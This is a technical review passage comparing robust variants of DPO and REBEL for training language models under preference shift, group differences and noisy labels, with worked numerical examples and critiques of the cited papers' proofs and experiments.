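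### The same pair under KLDPO and Dr. DPO

Dr. DPO also reweights the observed pairs and also measures the change by KL divergence, but its weights minimise the loss. Replacing τ with −β′ in the penalised loss turns KLDPO into Dr. DPO. With both parameters set to 1, the three-pair dataset gives:

| | DPO | KLDPO | Dr. DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight of pair 1 | 0.333 | 0.138 | 0.523 |
| Weight of pair 2 | 0.333 | 0.195 | 0.369 |
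| Weight of pair 3 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.108 |
| Loss | 0.767 | 1.008 | 0.576 |
| Pair 3's share of the gradient weight | 62% | 86% | 30% |

KLDPO treats pair 3 as an example of something that will be more common in deployment, while Dr. DPO treats it as probably mislabelled. If the label is wrong, KLDPO puts 86% of the gradient weight on an error. Choosing between the methods requires information that the losses do not contain, such as a re-annotated sample or data about the intended users.

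At τ = 1, KLDPO has the same minimiser as the average of exp(−m), the exponential loss used by AdaBoost, a classical algorithm for combining weak classifiers. AdaBoost is known to be sensitive to mislabelled examples, and KLDPO is sensitive to them for the same reason. In ordinary DPO, a pair's gradient weight never exceeds 1, however strongly the model's ranking contradicts the label, but under the exponential loss the weight is exp(−m), which has no upper limit.

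KLDPO and Dr. DPO also differ when people really disagree. Suppose again that 60% of users prefer response A to response B and that the dataset holds many labels for the pair. Under KLDPO the optimal odds are the true odds raised to the power τ/(τ + 1), which gives A a 55% chance of winning at τ = 1 and 51% at τ = 0.1. Dr. DPO moves the probability towards 100% instead. Staying closer to 50%, as KLDPO does, is a sensible hedge if the majority may change, but the model then learns less from labels that are perfectly representative.

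### A Wasserstein ball as a gradient penalty

A Wasserstein adversary can move the examples themselves. Suppose that it shifts each example zᵢ by a small vector δᵢ and that the root-mean-square length of the shifts may not exceed ρ. To first order, the loss of an example rises by the dot product of its gradient and its shift. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the most the adversary can add to the mean loss is

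$$\max_{\frac1n\sum_i\|\delta_i\|^2\le\rho^2}\ \frac1n\sum_i\nabla_z\ell(z_i)\cdot\delta_i=\rho\Big(\frac1n\sum_i\|\nabla_z\ell(z_i)\|^2\Big)^{1/2}$$

The adversary reaches this maximum by moving each example along the gradient of its loss with respect to the input, and it moves examples with larger gradients further. WDPO adds the right-hand side to the nominal loss as a penalty, which is large when small changes to an example would change its loss a lot.

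The DPO loss depends on the input through the margin m, so its gradient with respect to the input is −σ(−m) times the gradient of the margin. If all three margins had gradients of length 1, a radius of 0.1 would raise the mean loss from 0.767 to 0.820, and pair 3 would contribute 81% of the sum under the square root. So WDPO also concentrates on pairs the model gets wrong, unless their margins change unusually little with the wording.

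Tokens are integers and have no gradient, so Xu and colleagues take gradients with respect to the output of the embedding layer, the vectors that represent the tokens inside the model. The adversary shifts these vectors slightly and leaves the label unchanged. The shifted vectors usually don't correspond to any text.

This changes what WDPO protects against. In the exact objective the label is part of the example, so an adversary could reverse it, and the distance determines how far that moves the example. The adversary would gain most by reversing the label of pair 1, which has the largest margin. The gradient penalty cannot represent a reversed label, and it penalises pair 3 most. WDPO as trained makes the model less sensitive to changes in the representation of a prompt or response, which may well help with unfamiliar wording. But the paper is motivated by a shift in which other users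 would choose the other response to the same prompt, and none of the perturbations reverses the label.

Two further approximations separate the training loss from the objective:

- The theorem behind the penalty, by Gao and colleagues (2022), applies when the radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Such a radius suits sampling error but not a shift in preferences, which more data does not reduce.
- In distributed training each GPU sees only a few examples at a time, which makes the square root of their average noisy. Xu and colleagues drop the root and give each pair the loss ℓ + ρ‖∇ℓ‖². They justify this as an upper bound, since √x < x, but that inequality needs x > 1. In the three-pair example x is 0.275, and dropping the root nearly halves the penalty.

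The version without the root can still reasonably be interpreted as the first-order worst case for an adversary that has no fixed limit but incurs a penalty of ‖δ‖²/(4ρ) for each shift δ. Both methods thus end up replacing the hard limit that the theory assumes with a penalty.

### How fast the estimates converge

Xu and colleagues' guarantees apply to the exact objectives. They assume a log-linear model, in which a response's probability is proportional to exp(θ·ψ(x, y)), where ψ is a fixed vector of d features with length at most 1 and θ has length at most B. This is roughly a language model with everything frozen except a final layer that scores whole responses. They also assume coverage, meaning that under every distribution in the ambiguity set, the feature differences between the two responses vary in all directions by at least some κ > 0. This assumption fails when the set's radius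 is large enough.

Let θₙ be the WDPO solution for n pairs and θ* the solution with unlimited data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\|\theta_n-\theta^*\|^2\le\sqrt{\frac{8K^2\log(2/\delta)}{\gamma^2\kappa^2 n}},\qquad \gamma=\frac{\beta^2e^{4\beta B}}{(1+e^{4\beta B})^2},\quad K=\log(1+e^{4\beta B})$$

The distance between the two solutions therefore shrinks as n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) for ordinary DPO. Halving the bound takes 16 times as much data instead of 4 times. KLDPO has the same rate, with an extra constant that grows exponentially with the largest possible loss.

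The constants make the bound weaker than the rate suggests. With β = 0.1, B = 1, ten features and the best coverage that ten features allow, the 95% bound on the squared distance is about 10.3 for a million pairs. Two parameter vectors of length at most 1 can't have a squared distance above 4, so the bound is uninformative at this size. Even a tight bound would only establish that training finds roughly the right solution to the robust problem. Whether that solution suits the new users depends on whether their preferences lie inside the ambiguity set.

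Xu and colleagues add that the analysis extends to neural networks that are smooth and twice differentiable, which seems optimistic. Their proof relies on the DPO loss being strongly convex in θ, which they derive from the margin being linear in θ for a log-linear model. Smoothness alone does not make a neural network's loss convex.

### Robust REBEL

Sahu and Wells (2025), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, found a gap in this proof. Xu and colleagues bound the sampling error of the loss at a fixed θ and then apply the bound at θₙ, which depends on the same sample. That step needs a bound that holds for all θ at once. Sahu and Wells supply one, and their result depends explicitly on the number of features d. The original bound also depends on d, but only through the coverage constant κ, which usually falls as features are added.

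Their main change is to replace DPO with REBEL, a method that learns from numerical rewards. In each round the current model π_t writes two responses to a prompt, a reward function scores both, and training fits the change in log-odds to the difference between the scores:

$$\ell_t=\left(\frac1\eta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_1\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_2\mid x)}\right]-\big[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big]\right)^2$$

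Here η controls how far the model moves in each round. Robust REBEL puts an ambiguity set around the distribution of these examples and otherwise reuses the exponential weights and gradient penalty of Xu and colleagues. It adds a third version based on the χ² divergence, the average squared relative change in the probabilities.

The squared loss simplifies the theory because it keeps its curvature at large margins, where the logistic loss flattens out. Sahu and Wells first prove a rate of √(d/n) for the squared parameter error, up to logarithms, and then improve it to d/n for the Wasserstein and KL versions under extra regularity conditions. The faster rate matches non-robust training, and they conclude that robustness does not reduce REBEL's statistical efficiency. This is true of the dependence on n, but perhaps not of the constants. The slower KL bound contains a factor of exp(K²/λ), where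 K is 10 if all the parameters that define it equal 1. They also list the fast rate for WDPO and KLDPO among their contributions, but later say only that they expect the proof to carry over if certain conditions hold.

Unlike a binary label, a reward difference is a real number, so the loss has a gradient with respect to it and a Wasserstein adversary could shift it. But if the adversary shifted only the reward difference, the robust and ordinary problems would have the same solution, because the penalty would be 2ρ times the square root of the mean loss, which increases with the mean loss. Any protection must therefore come from shifting the text or from reweighting.

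In the χ² version, the printed formula for the worst case contains a factor of 2ε, where ε is the radius, but the standard derivation gives 1 + ε for the paper's definition of the divergence. With 2ε, the minimum is minus infinity for any radius below 0.5 unless the code restricts the search.

REBEL also needs a separate reward function, which DPO was invented to avoid. A developer who has only preference pairs must first train a reward model on them, and that model will reflect the same annotators' preferences.

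### Experiments with shifted rewards

In the most controlled test, Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write text with a particular emotion. A classifier scored the text for five emotions, and the reward was α times the anger score plus (1 − α) times the fear score. A second version of the reward multiplied powers of the two scores. They labelled pairs of completions with α at 0.1, which mostly rewards fear, and then evaluated the trained models with α from 0 to 1. DPO did best near the training value and got much worse as the reward moved towards anger. KLDPO and WDPO stayed roughly level and beat DPO under the shift. The paper presents these results as curves, without numerical values.

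The design isolates preference shift well, but it does not show why the robust methods did better. The classifier's scores lie between 0 and 1, so two rewards can differ by at most 1. If Xu and colleagues drew the labels from the Bradley–Terry model without rescaling the rewards, at least 27% of labels favour the lower-scoring text. KLDPO would give these labels extra weight, and the model would learn a weaker preference for fear. It would lose less when the reward switched to anger because training had changed it less. DPO with a larger β, or with fewer than the 40 epochs, might have produced a similar curve.

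Sahu and Wells repeated the emotion test on 64 held-out prompts. Ordinary REBEL degraded under the shift much as DPO did, WDPO and KLDPO improved modestly on DPO, and the robust REBEL versions did better still. The χ² version was the most stable. REBEL and its robust versions could all query a reward function during training, but DPO could not, so the fair test of robustness is to compare the robust versions with ordinary REBEL.

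Xu and colleagues' second test used ArmoRM, a reward model that scores responses on 19 objectives. They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on prompts from the public dataset HelpSteer2, labelling the response pairs with an equal mix of two objectives: truthfulness and complexity, helpfulness and coherence, or correctness and helpfulness. They then scored each model on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, honesty and ArmoRM's overall score, most of which had not been used to label that model's training pairs.

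Both robust methods beat DPO on all five measures for all three mixes, with the results again shown in plots. They won even on the objectives they were trained on, which is surprising because training for the worst case should reduce performance on the distribution that supplied the labels. DPO had probably overfitted. All the models here were trained for four epochs, and in the leaderboard experiment below the 1B DPO model did best after two.

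### The Open LLM Leaderboard

For the third experiment, Xu and colleagues sampled ten responses to each HelpSteer2 prompt and made a preference pair from the best and worst by ArmoRM's overall score. They evaluated the trained models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, which test instruction following (IFEval), general reasoning (BBH), hard mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science (GPQA), reasoning about stories (MuSR) and broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro). The table gives accuracies for DPO and for the robust setting with the highest average at each model size. The last column is the unweighted mean of the six accuracies.

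| Model and method | IFEval | BBH | MATH | GPQA | MuSR | MMLU-Pro | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1B, DPO | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.283 |
| 1B, KLDPO (τ = 0.05) | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.293 |
| 1B, WDPO (ρ = 0.01) | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.292 |
| 3B, DPO | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.330 |
| 3B, KLDPO (τ = 0.005) | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.387 |
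| 3B, WDPO (ρ = 0.005) | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.340 |
| 8B, DPO | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.368 |
| 8B, KLDPO (τ = 0.01) | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.420 |

There is no WDPO result at 8B because of the compute required. WDPO needs one gradient for the penalty and another for the parameters, while KLDPO needs little compute beyond that of ordinary DPO.

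KLDPO has the highest mean at every size, but at 8B the whole advantage comes from IFEval and MATH. On the other four benchmarks, the 8B means are 0.390 for DPO and 0.388 for KLDPO, and KLDPO is clearly worse on MuSR. DPO's MATH score at 8B is also suspicious, because an 8B model should not do worse on hard mathematics than a 1B model from the same family. DPO training probably damaged the 8B model, or at least disrupted its answer format, and KLDPO may mostly have avoided that damage. The comparison has no scores for the original model before preference training, which would show whether this happened, and it has no error bars.

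The experiment is useful evidence that KLDPO preserves abilities better than DPO in this training setup. It is weak evidence about preference shift, because the correct answers in these benchmarks do not depend on who is asking. The emotion and ArmoRM tests address preference shift more directly, though they use a classifier and a reward model in place of users.

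## Robustness to a change in prompts or user groups

Two methods reweight the training data to prepare for a change in prompts or users. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) lets an adversary reweight individual examples. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) lets the adversary reweight only whole groups, which the developer has to identify beforehand.

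### Which distribution the adversary can change

Mandal and colleagues apply total-variation DRO to both steps of RLHF, reward estimation and policy optimisation, and to DPO. Their DPO problem is

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\mathcal D:\ \mathrm{TV}(\mathcal D,\,\mathcal D_{\mathrm{src}})\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal D}\big[\ell(m)\big]$$

where $\mathcal D_{\mathrm{src}}$ is the training distribution. Their tables call this DR DPO, which is easy to confuse with Dr. DPO, so TV-DR-DPO is a clearer name.

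The paper presents the method as protection against shifts in the distribution of prompts, but 𝒟 in the formula is a distribution of whole examples, each with a prompt, two responses and a label. The same is true of reward estimation. The adversary chooses prompts alone only in policy optimisation, because the model being trained writes the responses at that stage. TV-DR-DPO therefore works at the dataset level, although it is motivated by prompt shifts, which probably explains why Wu and colleagues describe it as both dataset-level and prompt-level.

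The difference matters when several pairs share a prompt. The three pairs with margins of 2, 0.5 and −1.5 have a mean loss of 0.767. If pairs 2 and 3 have the same prompt and ρ = 0.1, an adversary that can change only the prompt distribution has to split the extra weight between them, which raises the mean loss to 0.864. An adversary that can reweight whole examples gives all the extra weight to pair 3, which raises the mean loss to 0.925.

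Mandal and colleagues also give two definitions of the distance, and only one of them excludes new prompts and reversed labels. Their algorithm excludes these too, because it gives weight only to sampled training examples.

### From the lowest loss to the highest

Each training step of TV-DR-DPO has four parts:

1. Draw a batch of n preference pairs.
2. Compute the DPO loss of each pair.
3. Find the weights that maximise the weighted loss, subject to a total-variation distance of at most ρ from equal weights.
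4. Update the model with the weighted gradient.

As usual with total variation, the adversary moves a share ρ of the weight from the lowest losses to the highest, so the robust loss is

$$\max_q \sum_i q_i\ell_i=(1-\rho)\,\bar\ell_{1-\rho}+\rho\,\ell_{\max}$$

Here $\bar\ell_{1-\rho}$ is the mean loss over the worst 1 − ρ share of the batch. Sorting the losses is enough to find the weights, although the published implementation uses a general convex solver. For the three pairs the results are:

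| ρ | Weight of pair 1 | Weight of pair 2 | Weight of pair 3 | Robust loss | Pair 3's share of the gradient weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.767 | 62% |
| 0.1 | 0.233 | 0.333 | 0.433 | 0.925 | 70% |
| 0.2 | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.533 | 1.082 | 75% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.267 | 0.733 | 1.374 | 86% |
| 0.667 or more | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.701 | 100% |

KLDPO changes all the weights smoothly, but total variation doesn't change pair 2's weight until pair 1's weight reaches zero. The effect of ρ also depends on the batch size. Mandal and colleagues train DPO with eight pairs per GPU. If each GPU computes its own weights, the pair with the highest loss gets 32.5% of the weight at ρ = 0.2 and 92.5% at ρ = 0.8.

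The method is therefore very vulnerable to label errors. If a tenth of the labels are reversed at random, 57% of batches of eight contain at least one reversed label. Once the model fits most of the correct labels, the pair with the highest loss will often be one of the reversed ones.

### The convergence result

Mandal and colleagues analyse log-linear models, in which the DPO loss is convex. They state that TV-DR-DPO gets within ε of the lowest possible robust loss, on average, after O(1/ε²) steps with batches of Õ(1/ε²) pairs, where Õ omits logarithmic factors. The method therefore uses Õ(1/ε⁴) sampled pairs in total, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent on a convex loss needs only O(1/ε²) pairs.

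The extra cost comes from bias. The worst case over a small batch is on average milder than the worst case over the full distribution, because the batch usually misses the worst examples. The key lemma limits this bias to

$$3B(1+2\rho)\sqrt{\frac{4+\log n}{n}}$$

where B is the largest possible loss. Its proof contains an error. Let r be the adversary's reweighting, written as a function on the unit interval. The proof claims that the L2 norm of r is at most its L1 norm, but on the unit interval the inequality goes the other way.

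A numerical example also contradicts the lemma. Suppose that one pair in ten million has a loss of B and all the others have a loss of zero. At ρ = 0.1 the adversary gives that one pair a tenth of the weight, but a batch of 100,000 contains it only 1% of the time. The bias is then about 0.099B, more than twice the 0.045B that the lemma allows. For total variation, the batch size must therefore depend on how rare the worst pairs are, as well as on ε. The χ² divergence does not have this problem, because limiting it also limits the L2 norm. Levy and colleagues had proved the corresponding result for χ² in 2020.

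For policy optimisation, Mandal and colleagues reweight the natural policy gradient, a reinforcement-learning update that accounts for how much each parameter change alters the model's outputs. They prove that the number of steps grows only with log(1/ε), with Õ(1/ε⁴) samples per step. The theorem assumes that every weight stays above a fixed positive minimum. A total-variation adversary violates this assumption once ρ reaches 1/n, because it can then remove all the weight from at least one example. The theorem also does not cover their experiments, which use a reweighted version of PPO, the standard RLHF algorithm.

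### Tests on other datasets

Mandal and colleagues trained Gemma-2B-it and Mistral-7B-Instruct on 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a collection of public preference datasets. They tested the models on held-out pairs from the same collection and on two other datasets, HHH Alignment and MT-Bench. The scores for DPO appear to be the percentage of pairs that the trained model puts in the right order:

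| ρ | Gemma, Unified-Feedback | Gemma, HHH | Gemma, MT-Bench | Mistral, Unified-Feedback | Mistral, HHH | Mistral, MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (DPO) | 60.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 | 69.5 | 75.5 | 67.7 |
| 0.1 | 61.3 | 68.9 | 61.9 | 69.7 | 77.3 | 67.9 |
| 0.2 | 61.7 | 69.0 | 62.5 | 70.1 | 78.7 | 69.4 |
| 0.4 | 62.2 | 68.5 | 64.4 | 71.5 | 80.6 | 72.1 |
| 0.6 | 63.8 | 69.3 | 64.1 | 72.2 | 80.1 | 71.9 |
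| 0.8 | 64.4 | 70.6 | 63.5 | 72.1 | 79.6 | 73.1 |
| 1.0 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 62.5 | 69.6 | 70.8 | 73.2 |

Mistral improves most, by up to 5.1 points on HHH Alignment and 5.5 on MT-Bench. The HHH gain is less certain than it looks because it probably amounts to only 11 test pairs. All the single-run HHH scores are multiples of 1/216, so the test set probably has 216 pairs.

The models also improved on Unified-Feedback itself, which involved no shift. For Gemma at ρ = 0.8, the gain on this dataset (3.5 points) was larger than on either of the others. Dr. DPO also improved accuracy without any shift or added noise, although it moves weight in the opposite direction. The two results come from different models and datasets, but together they suggest that part of the gain comes from weaknesses in the DPO baselines rather than from robustness.

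The results for reward models are weaker. On RewardBench, Gemma's average over five runs rose from 72.3 to 72.9 at ρ = 0.2, with standard errors of about 0.5, and fell to 61.0 at ρ = 0.4. Mistral's average was below the ordinary model's at every radius. Mandal and colleagues highlight better reasoning, including a gain of 23.4 points on a mathematics subset, but that gain comes from a single run at ρ = 0.4. Over five runs at the same radius, the overall reasoning score averaged 52.1, compared with 66.8 for ordinary training.

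Robust PPO, trained on only 5,000 items, made little difference to Gemma. It raised Mistral's MT-Bench score from 31.3 with ordinary PPO to 57.8 at ρ = 0.1, but 31.3 is far below the 50% expected from random guessing, which suggests that the ordinary PPO run had failed.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Ramesh and colleagues call their method group robust preference optimisation (GRPO). The acronym more often means group relative policy optimisation, an unrelated reinforcement-learning method in which a group is a set of sampled responses to one prompt. In Ramesh and colleagues' method, a group is either a set of people, such as respondents from one country, or a category of task.

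The method requires a group label g for every preference pair and minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ L_g(\theta)=\min_\theta\ \max_{\alpha}\ \sum_{g=1}^{K}\alpha_g L_g(\theta)$$

L_g is the mean DPO loss on group g, and the weights α_g are non-negative and sum to one. The ambiguity set therefore contains every mixture of the K known groups, including each group on its own.

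Always training on the currently worst group would be unstable, so the algorithm adjusts the group weights gradually. At each step it draws a random pair with loss ℓ, which comes from group g with probability N_g/N (the group's share of the data), and makes two updates:

$$\alpha_g\leftarrow\alpha_g\exp\!\Big(\eta_\alpha\frac{N}{N_g}\,\ell\Big),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\,\frac{N}{N_g}\,\alpha_g\nabla_\theta\ell$$

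Between the two updates, the method rescales the weights to sum to one. The factor N/N_g compensates for drawing small groups less often. Suppose pairs 1 and 2 belong to group A and pair 3 to group B. The group losses are then 0.301 and 1.701. If the weights start equal, η_α is 0.5, and the exact group losses replace random draws, B's weight rises to 0.67 after one weight update and 0.80 after two.

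For convex losses, the error bound after T steps shrinks as 1/√T and grows as √(N/N_min), where N is the size of the dataset and N_min is the size of the smallest group. Reaching the same bound therefore takes ten times as many steps if the smallest group has 1% of the data than if it has 10%.

Ramesh and colleagues also add the group's name to the prompt, which matters when groups want different answers. Suppose everyone in a group with 80% of the labels prefers response A, and everyone else prefers B. Without the name, ordinary DPO gives A an 80% chance of winning and the group-robust loss gives it 50%, which satisfies neither group. Adding the name lets the model learn a different answer for each group, but the deployed system must then include each user's group in the prompt.

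A group can have the highest loss because its members disagree, even when the model serves another group worse. If members of a group split 60–40 on every pair, no model can bring that group's loss below 0.673, while a group that splits 90–10 can reach 0.325. The algorithm may keep adding weight to the divided group after its loss can fall no further. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the objective can be too conservative and offer a version that mixes the worst group's loss with the average loss.

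### Five countries

Their main experiment uses GlobalOpinionQA, which contains multiple-choice survey questions and the share of people in each country who chose each answer. They took 572 questions for Nigeria, 570 for Egypt, 376 for India, 309 for China and 712 for Japan. The most popular answer in a country became the preferred response, and another answer, picked at random, became the rejected one. They trained Gemma-2B on 80% of the data and named the country in the prompt. They replaced the DPO loss with IPO (identity preference optimisation). IPO is a squared loss that pulls every margin towards 0.5, so it does not reward ever larger margins.

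Over five random seeds, the group-robust version had a lower loss and higher accuracy than ordinary IPO on the worst-off country, and a smaller gap between the best and worst countries. The paper plots these results without giving the numbers. The weights rose for groups 2 and 5, which started with the lowest accuracy. If the numbering follows the paper's order of countries, these are Egypt and Japan. Japan has the most data, so giving more weight to small groups would not have solved the problem.

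In simulations with two groups, weighting by group size did almost as well as the robust method when only the sizes differed. The robust method had a clear advantage when the groups also differed in how hard their preferences were to learn.

The survey experiment is a fair but small test for known groups. The experiment reserves a tenth of the data for testing, which is about 31 questions for China. The labels also hide disagreement within countries, because an answer that 51% of people chose counts the same as one that 95% chose.

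### Group labels or a radius

TV-DR-DPO needs no group labels, but someone has to choose its radius ρ. The group method instead needs the relevant groups to be specified in advance. If the developer has labels for countries but preferences differ mainly between age groups, the method may never give extra weight to the people who need it.

When the group labels do fit, they restrict the adversary to more realistic changes. Suppose a minority supplies 20% of the data, its examples do not overlap with the majority's, and only the minority uses the deployed model. The total-variation distance between training and deployment is 0.8. A TV-DR-DPO radius of 0.8 covers this change, but it also allows the adversary to put more than 80% of the weight on a single pair. The group method covers the same change by setting one α_g to 1. Every pair in the group keeps an equal share, so a mislabelled pair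 in a group of 300 gets 1/300 of the weight.

### Prompts that never appeared in training

Neither method can give weight to a prompt that is not in the data. Any benefit for new prompts has to come through the parameters that all prompts share. In a log-linear model with response features ψ, the gradient of the reweighted DPO loss is

$$-\beta\sum_i q_i\,\sigma(-m_i)\,\big[\psi(x_i,y_{w,i})-\psi(x_i,y_{l,i})\big]$$

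The weights $q_i$ determine how much each observed feature difference counts, but they cannot add a new one. If a new pair differs only in features that never differed within a training pair, its margin stays at zero whatever the weights are. So if medical accuracy were a separate feature and all the training pairs were about code, no reweighting would teach the model to prefer accurate medical answers.

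Real language models share features across topics, so reweighting may help on new prompts. For example, extra weight on coding pairs where a short, correct answer won may teach the model to value correctness over length in medical answers too. But the adversary selects pairs for their high loss, without using any information about the new prompts, so any match between the selected pairs and the new prompts is partly luck.

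In a relevant test with Gemma reward models, Mandal and colleagues removed the training data closest in origin to one of the test sets, then compared ordinary and robust training. Removing the HH dialogues, which like HHH Alignment come from Anthropic, lowered the ordinary model's HHH score from 83.3 to 78.2. With the same data removed, the model trained robustly at ρ = 0.2 scored 80.6. Without the Chatbot Arena conversations, which come from the same project as MT-Bench, the ordinary model scored 73.1 on MT-Bench, and the robust models scored lower at every radius.

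Even the gain on HHH Alignment may be noise. The paper reports two ordinary reward models trained without HH, one as the baseline for total variation and the other for χ², and their scores differ by 1.4 points on HHH Alignment and 2.2 on MT-Bench. Perturbing prompt embeddings, as TPO does, at least lets the adversary move away from the observed prompts. A more direct remedy is to collect some labelled pairs for the new prompts or user groups, which either method could then give more weight.

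## Correcting flipped labels with cDPO, rDPO and their successors

Dr. DPO and the DRO methods reweight examples without estimating how many labels are wrong. Other methods start from an explicit noise model and change the loss to match it. In the simplest model, each pair has a true label that is flipped with probability ε. This flip rate is below one half and the same for all pairs. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) uses this model to compare an existing correction, cDPO, with its own, rDPO.

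### Two corrections with opposite signs

Eric Mitchell proposed conservative DPO (cDPO) in a 2023 note. It treats the observed label as correct with probability 1 − ε and averages the two possible losses. Reversing a label raises the loss by the margin m, so the average simplifies:

$$\ell_{\text{cDPO}}=(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)=\ell(m)+\varepsilon m$$

cDPO uses label smoothing, a common technique for classifiers that lowers the target probability of the observed label from 1 to 1 − ε. For a single label, the loss is lowest when the margin m satisfies σ(m) = 1 − ε, which gives m ≈ 2.20 at ε = 0.1. If the margin grows beyond that, training reduces it.

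Robust DPO (rDPO) subtracts the reversed loss and rescales the result:

$$\ell_{\text{rDPO}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}=\ell(m)-\frac{\varepsilon m}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

With these coefficients, the rDPO loss averaged over random flips equals the DPO loss on the true label. If the margin is 2 under the true label and ε is 0.1, the observed label is right nine times out of ten, and the rDPO loss is then −0.123. One time in ten the label is flipped, so the observed margin is −2 and the loss is 2.377. The average is 0.127, the same as the DPO loss on the true label. Over the same flips, ordinary DPO averages 0.327 and cDPO averages 0.487, so cDPO's smoothing moves the average further from the true-label loss.

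There is also a third loss, the likelihood of the observed label under the noise model:

$$\ell_{\text{lik}}=-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m)+\varepsilon\,\sigma(-m)\big]$$

Chowdhury and colleagues show that cDPO is an upper bound on this loss, and they reject both because neither averages to the clean loss. That is a stricter requirement than it needs to be. With enough labels the likelihood is still lowest at the right margin, and a later method, FA-DPO, uses it. For the three pairs with margins of 2, 0.5 and −1.5, the losses at ε = 0.1 are:

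| | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Noisy-label likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of pair 1 | 0.127 | 0.327 | −0.123 | 0.217 |
| Loss of pair 2 | 0.474 | 0.524 | 0.412 | 0.514 |
| Loss of pair 3 | 1.701 | 1.551 | 1.889 | 1.403 |
| Gradient weight of pair 1 | 0.119 | 0.019 | 0.244 | 0.104 |
| Gradient weight of pair 2 | 0.378 | 0.278 | 0.503 | 0.314 |
| Gradient weight of pair 3 | 0.818 | 0.718 | 0.943 | 0.485 |
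| Pair 3's share of the gradient weight | 62% | 71% | 56% | 54% |

cDPO lowers every gradient weight by ε, and rDPO raises every one by ε/(1 − 2ε). Neither treats pair 3 as more suspect than the others. The likelihood does, because it uses the 33% chance that a slip produced pair 3's label.

Both corrections are called robust, but in different senses. If the true label always favours response A, a tenth of the labels are flipped, and the dataset holds many labels for the pair, DPO gives A a 90% chance of winning, cDPO 82% and rDPO 100%. cDPO limits how far any label can move the model, but leaves it less confident than the data support. rDPO is designed to recover the answer that clean labels would have produced.

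rDPO has a weakness when each pair has only one label, as in most datasets. Its gradient weight never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), however large the margin, so a model that can fit every observed label, including the flipped ones, can lower the rDPO loss without limit. The correction works only if the pairs share enough parameters for the correct labels to outweigh the flipped ones.

### As the flip rate approaches one half

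The constant ε/(1 − 2ε) is 0.125 at a flip rate of 10%, 0.75 at 30%, 2 at 40% and 24.5 at 49%. At a margin of 2, the rDPO loss is −3.87 at 40% and −48.9 at 49%. Its standard deviation over random flips also rises, from 0.75 at 10% to 4.9 at 40% and 50 at 49%. At 50% the loss is undefined, which is reasonable because such labels carry no information.

Chowdhury and colleagues point out that multiplying the loss by 1 − 2ε keeps its variance bounded and leaves the minimiser unchanged. This avoids the huge numbers, but it shrinks the useful signal by the same factor and leaves the relative weights of the pairs unchanged. At ε = 0.49, all gradient weights before this scaling lie between 24.5 and 25.5, so training raises the average margin while weighting pairs almost equally, whether or not the model already ranks them correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a model can degenerate when training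 doesn't distinguish between correctly and incorrectly ranked pairs.

The main theorem covers log-linear models trained with a known flip rate. With d parameters and n pairs, the shortfall in expected reward relative to the optimal model is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

rDPO therefore needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs to match DPO trained on clean labels: 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 6.25 at 30% and 25 at 40%. The theorem assumes that the reference model's responses vary in every feature direction. It also bounds the size of the parameters, which rules out the unlimited margins described above. For neural networks, the bound on the parameter error has an extra term that does not vanish with more data.

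### The first tests of rDPO

Chowdhury and colleagues first tested rDPO on IMDb film reviews. GPT-2-large wrote four continuations of each opening, and a sentiment classifier ranked them. The researchers kept only pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1, flipped each label with probability 0.4 and trained on 10,000 pairs. After 1,000 steps, rDPO's average reward was 0.99, the same as DPO's on clean labels. On the flipped labels, DPO averaged 0.88 and cDPO 0.83. The standard deviations, such as 0.32 for DPO, match a mixture of rewards near 0 and near 1, so they seem to describe the spread between generated reviews rather than between training runs. About 12% of DPO's reviews would then be negative.

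cDPO does poorly because its formula sets a target margin of only 0.41 at ε = 0.4, so training stops while the model is still close to the reference model. rDPO benefits in this test because the reward keeps rising as the text becomes more positive, and nothing in the score penalises moving too far from the reference model. The authors also applied both corrections to reward models for PPO. Average rewards were 0.78 without a correction, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the unbiased loss.

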